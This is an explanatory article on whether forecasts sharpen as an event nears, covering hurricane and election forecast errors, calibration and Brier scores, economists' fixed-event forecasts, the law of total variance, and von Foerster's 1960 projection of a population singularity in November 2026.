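# Can forecasts become more precise as a predicted event approaches?

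## What it means for a forecast to become more precise

Forecasts made shortly before an event usually come closer to what happens than forecasts made long before it. A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and the event or date it is about. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, predicts where the centre of each storm will be at set times up to five days ahead, and its staff measure the errors after the season. For the Atlantic in 2025, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average error of 162 nautical miles (300 km) at a lead time of five days, 85 at three days, 33 at one day and 20 at twelve hours. The error at twelve hours was about an eighth of the error at five days.

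The tendency of forecasts to improve as an event nears is so familiar that it can be mistaken for a law and applied too widely. Should forecasts improve as an event nears, and under what conditions? Can a forecaster coherently expect, today, to be more certain next year? Can the pattern justify putting a date on something decades away, far beyond the range at which anyone has checked forecasts against results? Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that it could. They calculated from past growth that world population would approach infinity around 13 November 2026, and held that forecasters could fix the date more precisely the nearer it came.

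Some of the improvement in the hurricane figures occurs because a storm has less time to move when the lead time is shorter. The forecasters compare their results with a baseline model that uses only the habits of past storms and the present storm's recent motion, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 this model's average error was 439 nautical miles at five days and 42 at twelve hours, a steeper improvement than the official forecast's. The official forecasts had their smallest advantage over the baseline at the shortest lead time (their error was 52% lower at twelve hours, against 72% at two days). A falling error is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has understood anything new, since the event may simply have become easier to predict.

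### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how narrow a forecast's stated range is, whether or not the range turns out to be right. The National Hurricane Center draws a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle's radius is 200 nautical miles for a five-day forecast and 39 for a one-day forecast, so the one-day forecast is about five times as precise. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, and it can be measured only after the event.

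A forecast can be more precise without being more accurate, as happened with the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Three months earlier, *Election forecast* (2026), from the new polling and forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, had the Democrats winning 230 seats in the House of Representatives, with a range of 211 to 253. When the site ran its model on the data available at the same point before the 2018 midterms, the central figure was also 230, but the range was wider, from 201 to 264. FiftyPlusOne attributed the difference to a combination of the map, which in 2026 gave the Democrats more Republican-leaning seats to pick up and fewer Democratic-leaning seats to lose, and greater polarization, which lowered the uncertainty in its forecast. The 2026 forecast was more precise, but by early December the Democrats had 260 seats with two races still uncalled, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats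 Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. That result was outside the 2026 range but would have been within the 2018 one.

This miss counts less against the model than it seems to, because a range that claims to hold the outcome 80% of the time should miss one time in five. FiftyPlusOne attached no percentage to its range in the August announcement, which makes the miss harder to judge. Over many forecasts, what matters is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should occur 70% of the time. Ebanks, Katz and King point out in *ElectIt*, a public forecast of the same elections, that a model that makes no mistakes is also badly calibrated, because its probabilities were not extreme enough. They add that no single election can show whether a model is well calibrated. One has to group events by the probability the model gave them, such as 10% or 20%, and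 count how many in each group occurred.

Weather forecasters can check their calibration every year. The hurricane center's staff estimate the chance that each patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within the next 48 hours and within the next seven days, in steps of 10%. They issued 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the 48-hour forecasts were generally well calibrated, but that patches given a 10% to 30% chance over seven days became tropical cyclones more often than forecast. So calibration, like accuracy, can depend on lead time. It doesn't have to, because a forecaster who knows little about next week can still be perfectly calibrated by giving chances that reflect that uncertainty.

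### Scoring a probability

Forecasters commonly compare probability forecasts using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. In August, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House, and on the eve of the election it gave them 98%. They won, so the August forecast scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 and the last one (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004. In the Senate, which the Democrats also won, the site's probability of a Democratic win rose from 55% to 79%, and its Brier score fell from about 0.20 to 0.04.

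If the Republicans had held the House, the August forecast would have scored better than the final one. It would have scored 0.72, and the final forecast 0.96, close to the worst possible. A later, more confident forecast scores worse if it is wrong, so it has to be justified by results over many events.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have a Brier score above 0, although Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, presents the score as a test of calibration and writes that such a forecaster would score 0. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on many questions and the events happen 70% of the time. The forecaster scores 0.09 on each event that happens and 0.49 on each that doesn't, for an average of 0.21. In general, a calibrated forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25,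 and reaches 0 only at 0% and 100%. A forecaster who stays calibrated therefore gets a better expected score by giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, such as by moving from 70% towards 98%.

Forecasts made shortly before an event can still be indecisive or disagree with each other. Morris records that, going into election day, one forecaster gave Democrats an 82% chance in the Senate while The Economist rated it a coin flip, though both had the same polls. A forecast can also be nearly certain about who will win without being accurate about the size of the win. On election morning, Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, converted the seat-by-seat ratings of three well-known groups of election analysts into totals for the House. All three sets of ratings implied an all but certain Democratic majority, but their central estimates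 of 235, 236 and 241 seats were about twenty seats too low.

### One event, many forecasts

The August and November figures for the House are fixed-event forecasts, a series of forecasts of the same event, revised as it approaches. Economists often publish such forecasts. For example, a ministry may predict growth for 2027 in the spring of 2026, again that autumn, and again the following spring. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, used 1,307 past forecasts of German growth to work out how wide the range around such figures should be. Their example is an economist who announces in mid-September that the economy will grow by 2.1% this year and 1.7% next year. Based on past errors, an 80% range would run from 1.75% to 2.45% for this year and from −0.3% to 3.7% for next year. The second range is more than five times as wide, although the two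 forecasts look equally precise.

The September forecast of this year's growth is precise because nearly all of what it predicts has already happened, and the economist has seen most of it, if only through imperfect early data. A year's growth is approximately a weighted sum of weekly growth rates from the start of the previous year to the end of the year in question, with the heaviest weights in the middle and very light ones at both ends. By mid-September about fifteen weeks remain, and on Krüger and Plett's weights they account for less than 5% of the total. For next year's growth, the weeks still to come account for about three-quarters.

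Forecasts therefore need not become more precise at a steady rate. In the simple model that Krüger and Plett matched to the German record, the typical error is nearly flat until about eighty weeks before the end of the year, then falls steeply between about seventy and twenty weeks. Waiting from week 100 to week 85 gains almost nothing, because hardly any of the relevant weeks have arrived yet. Anyone applying this pattern to events decades away has to account for that flat stretch.

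An earlier study of such series bears on whether a forecaster can expect to become more certain. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, showed that a rational forecaster's successive revisions of the same forecast should fluctuate randomly. If one could tell in advance that the next revision would be upward, one should have made it already. (They called their approach "fixed horizon", a term that Krüger and Plett use for the opposite arrangement, in which the lead time stays constant and the target moves.)

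### When the date itself is the unknown

Forecasts of storm positions, election results and annual growth are all made for a date known in advance. In August, everyone knew that the election was 92 days away, but not how it would turn out. In a known-date task like this, the lead time is known when the forecast is made, and "as the event approaches" means only that time passes.

Forecasting a volcanic eruption is a different task because the unknown is the date. Suppose a geologist publishes a forecast every January, and the volcano erupts in January 2040. The geologist can then calculate that the January 2030 forecast had a lead time of ten years and the January 2039 forecast a lead time of one, and can plot their errors by lead time. But in January 2039 the geologist could not have known where that year's forecast belonged on the plot. If the volcano had stayed quiet until January 2089,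 the same forecast, made on the same evidence, would have had a lead time of fifty years. If it never erupted, none of the forecasts would have a lead time. When the date of an event is unknown, nobody can be certain that the event is approaching until it has happened.

Forecasts improve near the event, so a forecast for an election that the calendar puts close is probably good. The same reasoning is circular when the forecast itself is the evidence that the event is near, as it can be for a volcanic eruption. Forecasters can set a fixed date by asking whether the volcano will erupt before some deadline, as the hurricane center does with its 48-hour and seven-day windows, but the eruption may be no closer when the deadline is near.

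A forecaster who does not know the date can still say something exact, by spreading probability over all the dates on which the event might happen. The result is a probability distribution over dates. Imagine that at the start of 2027 the geologist gives these chances:

| By the end of | Chance that the volcano has erupted |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2041 | 30% |
| 2051 | 50% |
| 2071 | 75% |
| 2101 | 90% |

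The remaining 10% covers every later date and the possibility that the volcano never erupts. The median is the date by which the chance of an eruption reaches one half, which is the end of 2051. The 80% range leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, so it runs from the end of 2031 to the end of 2101. Its width, seventy years, measures the forecast's precision. Quoting only the median ("the volcano will erupt around 2051"), as people often do in public arguments about distant events, leaves out nearly all of this information.

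Suppose five years pass and the geologist learns only that the volcano has not erupted. The 10% probability assigned to those years is gone, and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of an eruption by the end of 2051 is now 40/90, or 44%, so the median is later than 2051. If the geologist spreads the probability evenly between 2051 and 2071, the new median is around the end of 2055, about four years later than before. This shift does not mean that anything has gone wrong with the forecast. After five years of waiting, the median is only about one year closer, and any real gain in precision would have to come from evidence about the volcano.

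Three views differ on whether such evidence exists. The first is that good forecasts become more precise on average, because a forecaster who uses new information properly will tend to do better later than earlier, even if this doesn't happen in every case. The second is that forecasters can use a trend to date a distant transition more and more closely. A transition is a large and lasting change of regime, such as the collapse of an ocean current or the arrival of human-level AI. On this view, a long enough record of the approach to a transition can make up for the lack of a scheduled date. The third view is that some events come with no sign that they are near, so the last forecast before them is no better informed than one made decades earlier. This is compatible with the first view, since an average allows for exceptions, but it is much harder to reconcile with the second, at least when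 both are applied to the same event.

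## The case that a good forecast sharpens on average

The strongest general reason to expect good forecasts to become more precise is the law of total variance, a theorem of probability that does not depend on any forecaster's track record.

Call the unknown date *T*. Its variance, Var(*T*), is the average squared distance between the date and the forecaster's central estimate, which here is the mean of the probability distribution. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in years and so is easier to picture. If some new information is on its way, then

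Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | new information)] + Var(E[*T* | new information])

E means an average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the forecaster's uncertainty today, measured as variance. The first term on the right is the variance that will remain after the news arrives, averaged over everything the news might be. The second term measures how far the central estimate is likely to move when the news arrives. It is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Expected remaining variance therefore cannot rise as information accumulates, and it falls whenever the news might move the central estimate. This holds for any event, however far off it is.

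### A worked example

Suppose a geologist expects an eruption around 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years and so a variance of 100. A new ground survey will give a second, independent estimate of the date, and its error also has a standard deviation of 10 years. If both errors follow a bell curve, one divided by the variance of the combined estimate equals one divided by the old variance plus one divided by the variance of the new evidence. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) starts from this rule. In the geologist's case, 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, so the new variance is 50 and the new standard deviation is about 7.1 years.

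The two estimates are equally reliable, so the geologist's new central estimate is halfway between them. If the survey gives 2080, the new estimate is 2070. Before seeing the survey, the geologist should expect its result to vary around 2060 with a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, a standard deviation of 14.1 years, because either estimate could be wrong, or both. The central estimate moves half as far as the result, so its standard deviation is about 7.1 years and its variance is 50. That variance and the 50 that remains after the survey add up to the original 100, as the law requires.

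A forecaster who expects to become much more precise should therefore also expect the central date to move a lot, in a direction nobody can predict. Halving the standard deviation from 10 years to 5 reduces the variance from 100 to 25. The difference of 75 is the variance of the expected movement in the central estimate, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.7 years. Poor evidence narrows the forecast much less and moves the central estimate much less. If the survey's error had a standard deviation of 30 years, the geologist's standard deviation would fall only from 10 years to 9.5, and the central estimate would typically move by about three years.

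### What the law leaves open

The law describes an average over all the news that might arrive, so a particular piece of news can still widen the range. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the volcano is of a regular kind, whose eruptions geologists can date with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a 10% chance that it is of an irregular kind, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The central estimate is 2060 either way. Today's variance is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 900 = 112.5, which gives a standard deviation of 10.6 years. Geologists then learn from a rock sample which kind it is. There is a 90% chance that the standard deviation falls to 5 years and a 10% chance that it rises to 30. The average variance afterwards is still 112.5, because the sample could not change the central estimate.

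Something similar happened to forecasts of US economic growth for 2002. *How Quickly is Macroeconomic Uncertainty Resolved?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2007) tracks them month by month. The average forecast was 2.7% in early September 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, it fell to 1.2% in October, the largest one-month revision in more than a decade, and then to 0.8% in November. The spread between forecasters more than doubled, from about 0.7 percentage points to about 1.6. Disagreement between forecasters isn't the same as each forecaster's own uncertainty, but that probably rose too. Growth was ultimately just under 2.5%, so the forecast from before the attacks was more accurate than the ones that followed, even though forecasters knew more by then and weren't necessarily wrong to react as they did.

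The law also describes the effect of information, not of time passing. If an event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens, the expected variance of its date falls only because the event may occur, and a forecaster who is still waiting has as wide a range as at the start. If the event may never happen, its date has no finite variance. One can still apply the law to the probability that the event happens before a set deadline, using *p*(1 − *p*), the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecaster, in place of the variance of the date.

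How quickly the range should narrow depends entirely on what evidence arrives and when. The law does not apply to a forecaster who misreads the evidence. Whether real forecasters meet its conditions has to be tested with data, and most of the data come from fixed-event forecasts of growth and inflation.

### Tests on revisions

One test of forecasts looks only at their revisions, which should fluctuate randomly if the forecaster is rational. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Revisions of an efficient forecast should not correlate with earlier ones. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, so one upward revision tended to follow another. Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978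 to 1982, by four major forecasters and by the consensus of forecasters. They found that forecasters took in news slowly, as one would expect if they disliked making large, sudden changes.

This does not stop errors from falling as the event approaches, and it can make the fall look steeper than it should. A forecaster who acts on only half of January's news makes a larger error in January than the evidence required, then catches up by June. Part of the improvement between January and June then comes from news that was already available in January.

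Forecasters still leave some information unused. Alves, Areosa and Carvalho (2026), in *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts*, extracted better inflation forecasts from a survey of US professionals by modelling the delays and distortions in how they use information. This would not have worked if the professionals had already used all the information in their own forecasts. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026), however, found that most individual forecasters revised rationally, judged by the direction of their revisions. They took each forecaster's change between the forecast for the next quarter and the estimate made once that quarter had arrived, and checked its direction against the signs of earlier errors.

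That result concerns a very short lead time. For long lead times, *Long-Run Inflation Expectations* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that professional forecasters overreact to news about long-run inflation and make persistent, predictable errors. A forecaster who overreacts tends to reverse part of each revision later, which produces a negative correlation between revisions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) also proposes an interpretation of that pattern. So the condition that forecasters use information well seems hardest to meet at long lead times.

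### Tests on errors

Errors provide a more direct test. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) starts from the fact that a forecaster in June can always repeat the forecast from January. If the June forecast makes the best use of what the forecaster knows, its average squared error cannot be larger than January's, and it must be smaller if the forecaster has learned anything relevant since January.

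The comparison has to be between forecasts of the same event. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the US economy, which became much less volatile around 1984. In 1982, a forecast of growth in 1983 could easily have had a larger expected error than a forecast of growth in 1985, because 1985 was a calmer year.

They also derive a version of the law of total variance for a whole record of forecasts, in which the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the average squared error. As errors shrink, the forecasts have to vary more from one year to the next, so good forecasts made far in advance should be close to the long-run average, and only the late ones should stray from it. One can check this without knowing the outcomes, but bad forecasts can easily pass. Nordhaus gave the example of a baboon wired to a random-number generator, whose revisions would be perfectly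 unpredictable but whose forecasts would be worthless.

Patton and Timmermann tested US Federal Reserve staff forecasts of growth and two measures of inflation, from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. Over 79 quarters from 1981 to 2000, they rejected the hypothesis that the staff made the best use of information for all three series. Most of the rejections came from tests of the revisions. But the forecasts of one inflation measure also varied more at long lead times than at short ones, the opposite of what should happen. In a sample of 89 quarters, forecasts of the other measure violated the requirement that errors should not grow as the date approaches.

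A wrong model can produce that failure even when the forecaster applies it consistently. Patton and Timmermann work through a hypothetical case in which a quantity depends strongly on its value two periods earlier and only weakly on its value one period earlier, but the forecaster believes that only the last period matters. The newest observation is informative, but the forecaster gives it the wrong weight, so the average squared error rises from 0.64 of the quantity's variance two periods ahead to 0.75 one period ahead.

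### Do forecasters state narrower ranges?

The tests described so far use a single best guess. Some surveys also ask each forecaster to assign probabilities to ranges of growth or inflation, so researchers can check whether forecasters' stated uncertainty shrinks as the event approaches. Clements, Rich and Tracy used two of these surveys, a US survey from 1992 to 2019 and the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2019. They looked at forecasters who had given all four quarterly forecasts for a year in at least seven years, which left about 37 people or institutions in the US survey and about 40 in the European one.

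On average, stated variances declined towards the end of the year. Some individuals' variances stayed flat or rose, but rarely by enough to rule out chance. Clements and colleagues tested each forecaster separately, using three measures of uncertainty and several selections of forecasters. They rejected the hypothesis of shrinking variance for at most 17% of the US forecasters and 14% of the European ones, and for none in many versions of the test. At the threshold they used, up to 10% could fail by chance. They acknowledge that the tests would probably miss modest violations because there were so few years of data per forecaster. The results are therefore good evidence that most forecasters do not behave very differently from the theory, but weaker evidence that they follow it closely.

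Sebastiano Manzan had reached the opposite conclusion from the same two surveys in 2021. The disagreement is mainly about method. Manzan used a test designed for best guesses, whose revisions should be unpredictable, but applied it to stated variances, which should shrink predictably. When Clements and colleagues ran that test on their own data, 70% to 100% of forecasters failed it. Their objection to the test is convincing because they show mathematically that even optimal variance forecasts would fail it.

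A narrower stated range is useful only if the errors are smaller too. Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the two in *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), using the US survey from 1982 to 2022 at eight lead times from two years to one quarter. If stated ranges are meaningful, a forecaster who is 50% more uncertain should make errors about 50% larger. Within three quarters of the end of the year, the data were consistent with this for both growth and inflation. More than five quarters out, stated uncertainty about growth had no detectable relationship with the errors. For inflation, the relationship at long lead times was only 20% to 50% as strong as it should have been.

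The ranges are also the wrong width, and the error changes with lead time. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes another New York Fed analysis from the same week, which found forecasters fairly accurate in the near term but overconfident a year or two ahead. Clements and Galvão found that survey forecasters overstate their uncertainty relative to their actual errors, and that statistical models come closer at short lead times. If both findings are right, stated ranges start too narrow and end too wide, so forecasters improve more than their ranges suggest.

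A published forecast also isn't always what the forecaster believes. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) studied about 100 forecasters a year who predicted US inflation on the financial data service Bloomberg from 2010 to 2019. In an average month, only 43% of them changed their forecast, and the average change was a quarter of a percentage point. Errors fell steadily through the year but had not reached zero with a month to go. The share of forecasters making changes also fell, even though more information was available later in the year. Errors would have fallen faster for someone who assumed that the latest month's inflation would continue.

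Baley and Turen explain this with two motives besides accuracy. Forecasters are reluctant to change a published number, and they don't like to be far from the consensus, which every Bloomberg user can see. Published forecasts can therefore stay the same while forecasters' beliefs change, and then jump. An earlier version of *Lumpy Forecasts* also looked at 2008–09 and 2020–21, when inflation was much more volatile. Forecasters revised more often in those years, and their errors rose sharply.

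### When the narrowing starts

The slow start that Krüger and Plett found in German growth forecasts also appears in the growth and inflation forecasts that Patton and Timmermann examined in 2007. Over lead times of 24 months down to one, uncertainty fell more slowly in the first twelve months than in the last twelve. Their simplest model explains why. Growth in each month has a lasting part, some of which carries over to the next month, and a random part that does not. Before the target year begins, news is useful only for what it reveals about the lasting part, whose effect fades. If 90% of the lasting part carries over each month, a month's news reduces the variance by only about 8% as much as a month's news that arrives one year later, and the reduction approaches zero for even earlier news.

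Beyond some distance into the future, forecasts are no better than the long-run average. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada study, notes that weather forecasters generally don't publish forecasts beyond that point. Economists have had little agreement on where it lies. In *How far can we forecast?*, a discussion paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) tried to locate it using the average forecasts of professionals in the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, from 1996 to 2016. They counted a forecast as informative if its average squared error was smaller than that from always predicting the average outcome, or, in a second test, if it was positively correlated with what happened.

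Breitung and Knüppel concluded that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. For quarterly growth, the median limit across countries was 1.5 quarters on one test and 2 on the other. For inflation it was 3 quarters, which is less impressive than it sounds because the survey asked about price rises over a whole year, part of which had already passed. At lead times beyond the limit, the US inflation forecasts made in 2016 settle at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average of the preceding two decades.

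These limits may be somewhat too short. Breitung and Knüppel also ran their tests on simulated data that were faintly predictable at all four lead times they tried. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests most often put the limit at one period and gave the right answer in only 1% to 3% of runs. However, information that is so hard to detect would not narrow a forecaster's range by much. Two years before the event, the forecaster's variance has hardly begun to fall, which is consistent with the law of total variance.

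Sometimes forecast error hardly falls later either. In *The closer we get, the better we are?*, Goldstein and Zilberfarb (2023) used a survey of Israeli firms covering periods of triple-digit, moderate and low inflation. The firms' forecasts became significantly more accurate as the date approached when inflation was high or moderate, but not when it was low. Goldstein and Zilberfarb explain that inflation had become harder to predict, so firms had less reason to pay attention to it.

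## The case for dating a distant transition from a trend

Professional forecasts of economic growth are barely informative beyond a few quarters, yet the physicist von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois predicted the date of an event 66 years away. To justify such a long lead time, they relied on almost two thousand years of world population estimates. If a population obeys the right growth law, anyone who knows its size can also calculate the time left before the event, whereas a geologist can't tell from a quiet volcano when it will erupt.

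### A growth law with an end date

In the simplest model of a population of size *N*, births and deaths occur at fixed rates per member. Von Foerster and colleagues call the difference between the two rates productivity, *a*, and the population grows by *aN* a year. If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially, so it keeps doubling in the same length of time and never becomes infinite.

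Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as the population grows, because its members compete for food and space. Growth then levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans differ because they can communicate. People can form coalitions, and a population with strong enough links between its members acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people may then mean better protection and better living conditions, so productivity rises with *N*:

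*a* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1/*k*)

Here *a*₀ and *k* are constants to estimate from data. When *k* is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only 200 years in total, and the formula gives an infinite population at the end of that period. A date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value is called a finite-time singularity.

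Putting this productivity into the growth equation and solving it gives the population at any time *t*:

*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

*K* is another constant, and *t*₀ − *t* is the time left. As *t* approaches *t*₀, the denominator approaches zero and *N* becomes infinite, so von Foerster and colleagues named *t*₀ "doomsday".

### The fit to two thousand years

They found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy another. They left 1958 out of the calculations. They then used least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared deviations from the data. The results were *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, *K* = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and *k* = 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

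Because *k* is so close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In 1960, with 66 years left, that gives 2.7 billion people. Von Foerster and colleagues were impressed that such a simple curve had held through several technological revolutions. They argued that people had developed the technology to feed themselves for over 100 generations, so one could be fairly confident that they would do so for at least three more.

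They knew that the law could not hold at every scale. Run backwards, it gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of the beginning of the universe. They explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back. This is reasonable, but it means that the law holds only while its mechanism does, in the future as well as in the past.

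The fit is also less secure than the small errors suggest. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, does not see how anyone did such a calculation in the age of the slide rule. He thinks the researchers probably chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other two constants, which is much easier. If so, it is hard to know what the ±5.50 years measures.

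For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, but Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, cite an estimate of about 300 million. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted current estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that this law describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000. On those data its singularity falls in 2030, close to the 1960 result. Population before 1700 followed a slower curve, with a singularity in the year 3130. By 1960, then, the law had held for about 13 generations, which is a much weaker basis for extending it by three more.

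### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

In one short paragraph of the 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues claim that predictions of doomsday become more precise as the date approaches. By their estimate, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years if he had had their formula and the evidence about world population available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about 10 years themselves, because they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation.

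The table compares each error with the time then left, taking 800, 1600 and 1810 as representative years for the three rulers.

| Forecaster | Year | Years left until 2026.87 | Stated error (years) | Error as a share of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 | 300 | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 | 110 | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1810 | 217 | 30 | 14% |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | 67 | 10 | 15% |

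Between Charlemagne's time and 1960, the error in years shrinks by a factor of 30, mostly because the time left shrinks by a factor of 18. As a share of the time left, the error falls only from 24% to 15%, presumably because later forecasters would have had better population figures.

None of the three rulers made such a forecast. The figures describe how well a forecaster could have done with a formula that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960. Someone who had only the evidence of the time might have done far worse. For example, a forecaster in 1700 who followed Yakovenko's curve for the preceding centuries would have dated the singularity about 1,100 years later than 2026. The year 1700 falls between Elizabeth I, whose supposed error was 110 years, and Napoleon, whose supposed error was 30.

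The figure of 4 percent depends on measuring the extrapolation in years, which compares roughly 70 years with a record of nearly 2,000. If the extrapolation is instead measured in doublings of the population, the fitted curve has about five doublings between the year 1 and 1958, and infinitely many between 1958 and doomsday.

### Why the error shrinks

If *k* is exactly 1, the formula can be turned round to give the time left:

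time left = *K*/*N*

In 1975 the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used this relation to calculate the date from a single population count. World population in 1972 was 3.73 billion, and he put *K* at 200 billion. Dividing *K* by the population gives 54 years, and counting from 1972 gives a date of 2026.

A percentage error in *N* or *K* produces about the same percentage error in the time left. If the true population in 1972 was 10% higher than the count, the time left would have been 49 years instead of 54, and doomsday would come five years earlier. If Charlemagne had made the same 10% undercount, the date would have been wrong by about 110 years, because the time left was so much longer.

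One can check the 10-year uncertainty claimed in 1960 in the same way. The fitted value of *K* was uncertain by about 8%, and population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 10.6% (the square root of 8² + 7²). That is about seven years out of 67, so a claim of ten is not unreasonable.

Yakovenko shows the same thing with a graph of 1/*N*, which under this law falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. Extending the line to zero gives the date. A 7% error in 1/*N* shrinks to a tiny distance on the graph as the population grows and the line nears zero.

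So a forecaster who knew that the law would continue to hold could date the singularity more precisely with every census. By late 2016, with ten years left, there would have been about 18 billion people, and a 10% error in counting them would have moved the date by only one year. This is the most favourable case for the second view, because the trend itself provides the new evidence.

The forecast becomes more precise only if the time left actually shrinks. Von Foerster and colleagues also derived that productivity equals *k* divided by the time left, so a growth rate of 1.5% a year implies that doomsday is 66 years away. If growth had stayed at 1.5% after 1960, as it would in an exponentially growing population, someone using the growth rate in 2010 would still have found 66 years left, which puts doomsday in 2076. An error of 15% would still have been ten years, so the forecast would have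 been no more precise than it was fifty years earlier. If growth slows, as it has since the late 1960s, the date calculated from the growth rate moves away faster than time passes.

The margin of ±5.50 years covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a model, assuming the model is true. It leaves out model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model is true or will stay true. More population counts can reduce parameter uncertainty indefinitely, but they reduce model uncertainty only by showing that the model has held so far, and it could still fail after the latest count.

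### What the authors meant

The best defence of the 1960 paper is that its prediction was conditional. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity on the given date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Demographers distinguish a projection, which is what follows from an assumption, from a forecast, which also includes the claim that the assumption will hold. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot returned to that distinction in a 1962 paper in Science, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

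The exact day was a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that a margin of five and a half years is too wide to predict a specific day. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, which made the joke possible. Or, if Roodman is right about the method, the value itself may have been part of the joke.

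The forecast was meant to persuade people to prevent the outcome. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population constant as a thermostat holds temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. They mentioned a proposal to tax larger families, and noted that space travel would work only if the travellers were not allowed to return. Time wrote in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, its 1960 article on the paper, that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention.

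Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, gives a similar account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted humanity to act on population growth before finite resources forced it to. Rocha also attributes to him the larger point that past data cannot predict the future of systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The call for a peoplo-stat fits this reading, but the paragraph about Charlemagne fits it less well, because there the paper treats a longer record and a shorter extrapolation as good reasons to trust the date.

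A defender can also read the date as a deadline: the law has to fail before *t*₀, because a finite planet cannot hold an infinite population. If the Earth can hold at most 10 billion people, population would reach that limit about 18 years before *t*₀, so growth would have to depart from the curve by about 2009. If it can hold 50 billion, growth would have to do so by about 2023. The argument therefore allows for great uncertainty about the planet's capacity.

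However, the deadline is a weaker result than a date, because it gives the latest time at which the growth must change but doesn't indicate how much earlier the change might come. The growth rate peaked in 1968, only eight years after the paper appeared.

### Later dates from growth curves

Johansen and Sornette have since dated a singularity in much the same way. They fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found that all three captured the acceleration of population growth. When they estimated the date from the data instead, a simple power law gave 2078. They then added oscillations that become faster as the singularity approaches, and fitted the new curve to eight versions of the population series, most of them made by removing a few points from one end. Seven versions gave 2052 ± 10 years, but the version that ended in 1970 gave a significantly different result.

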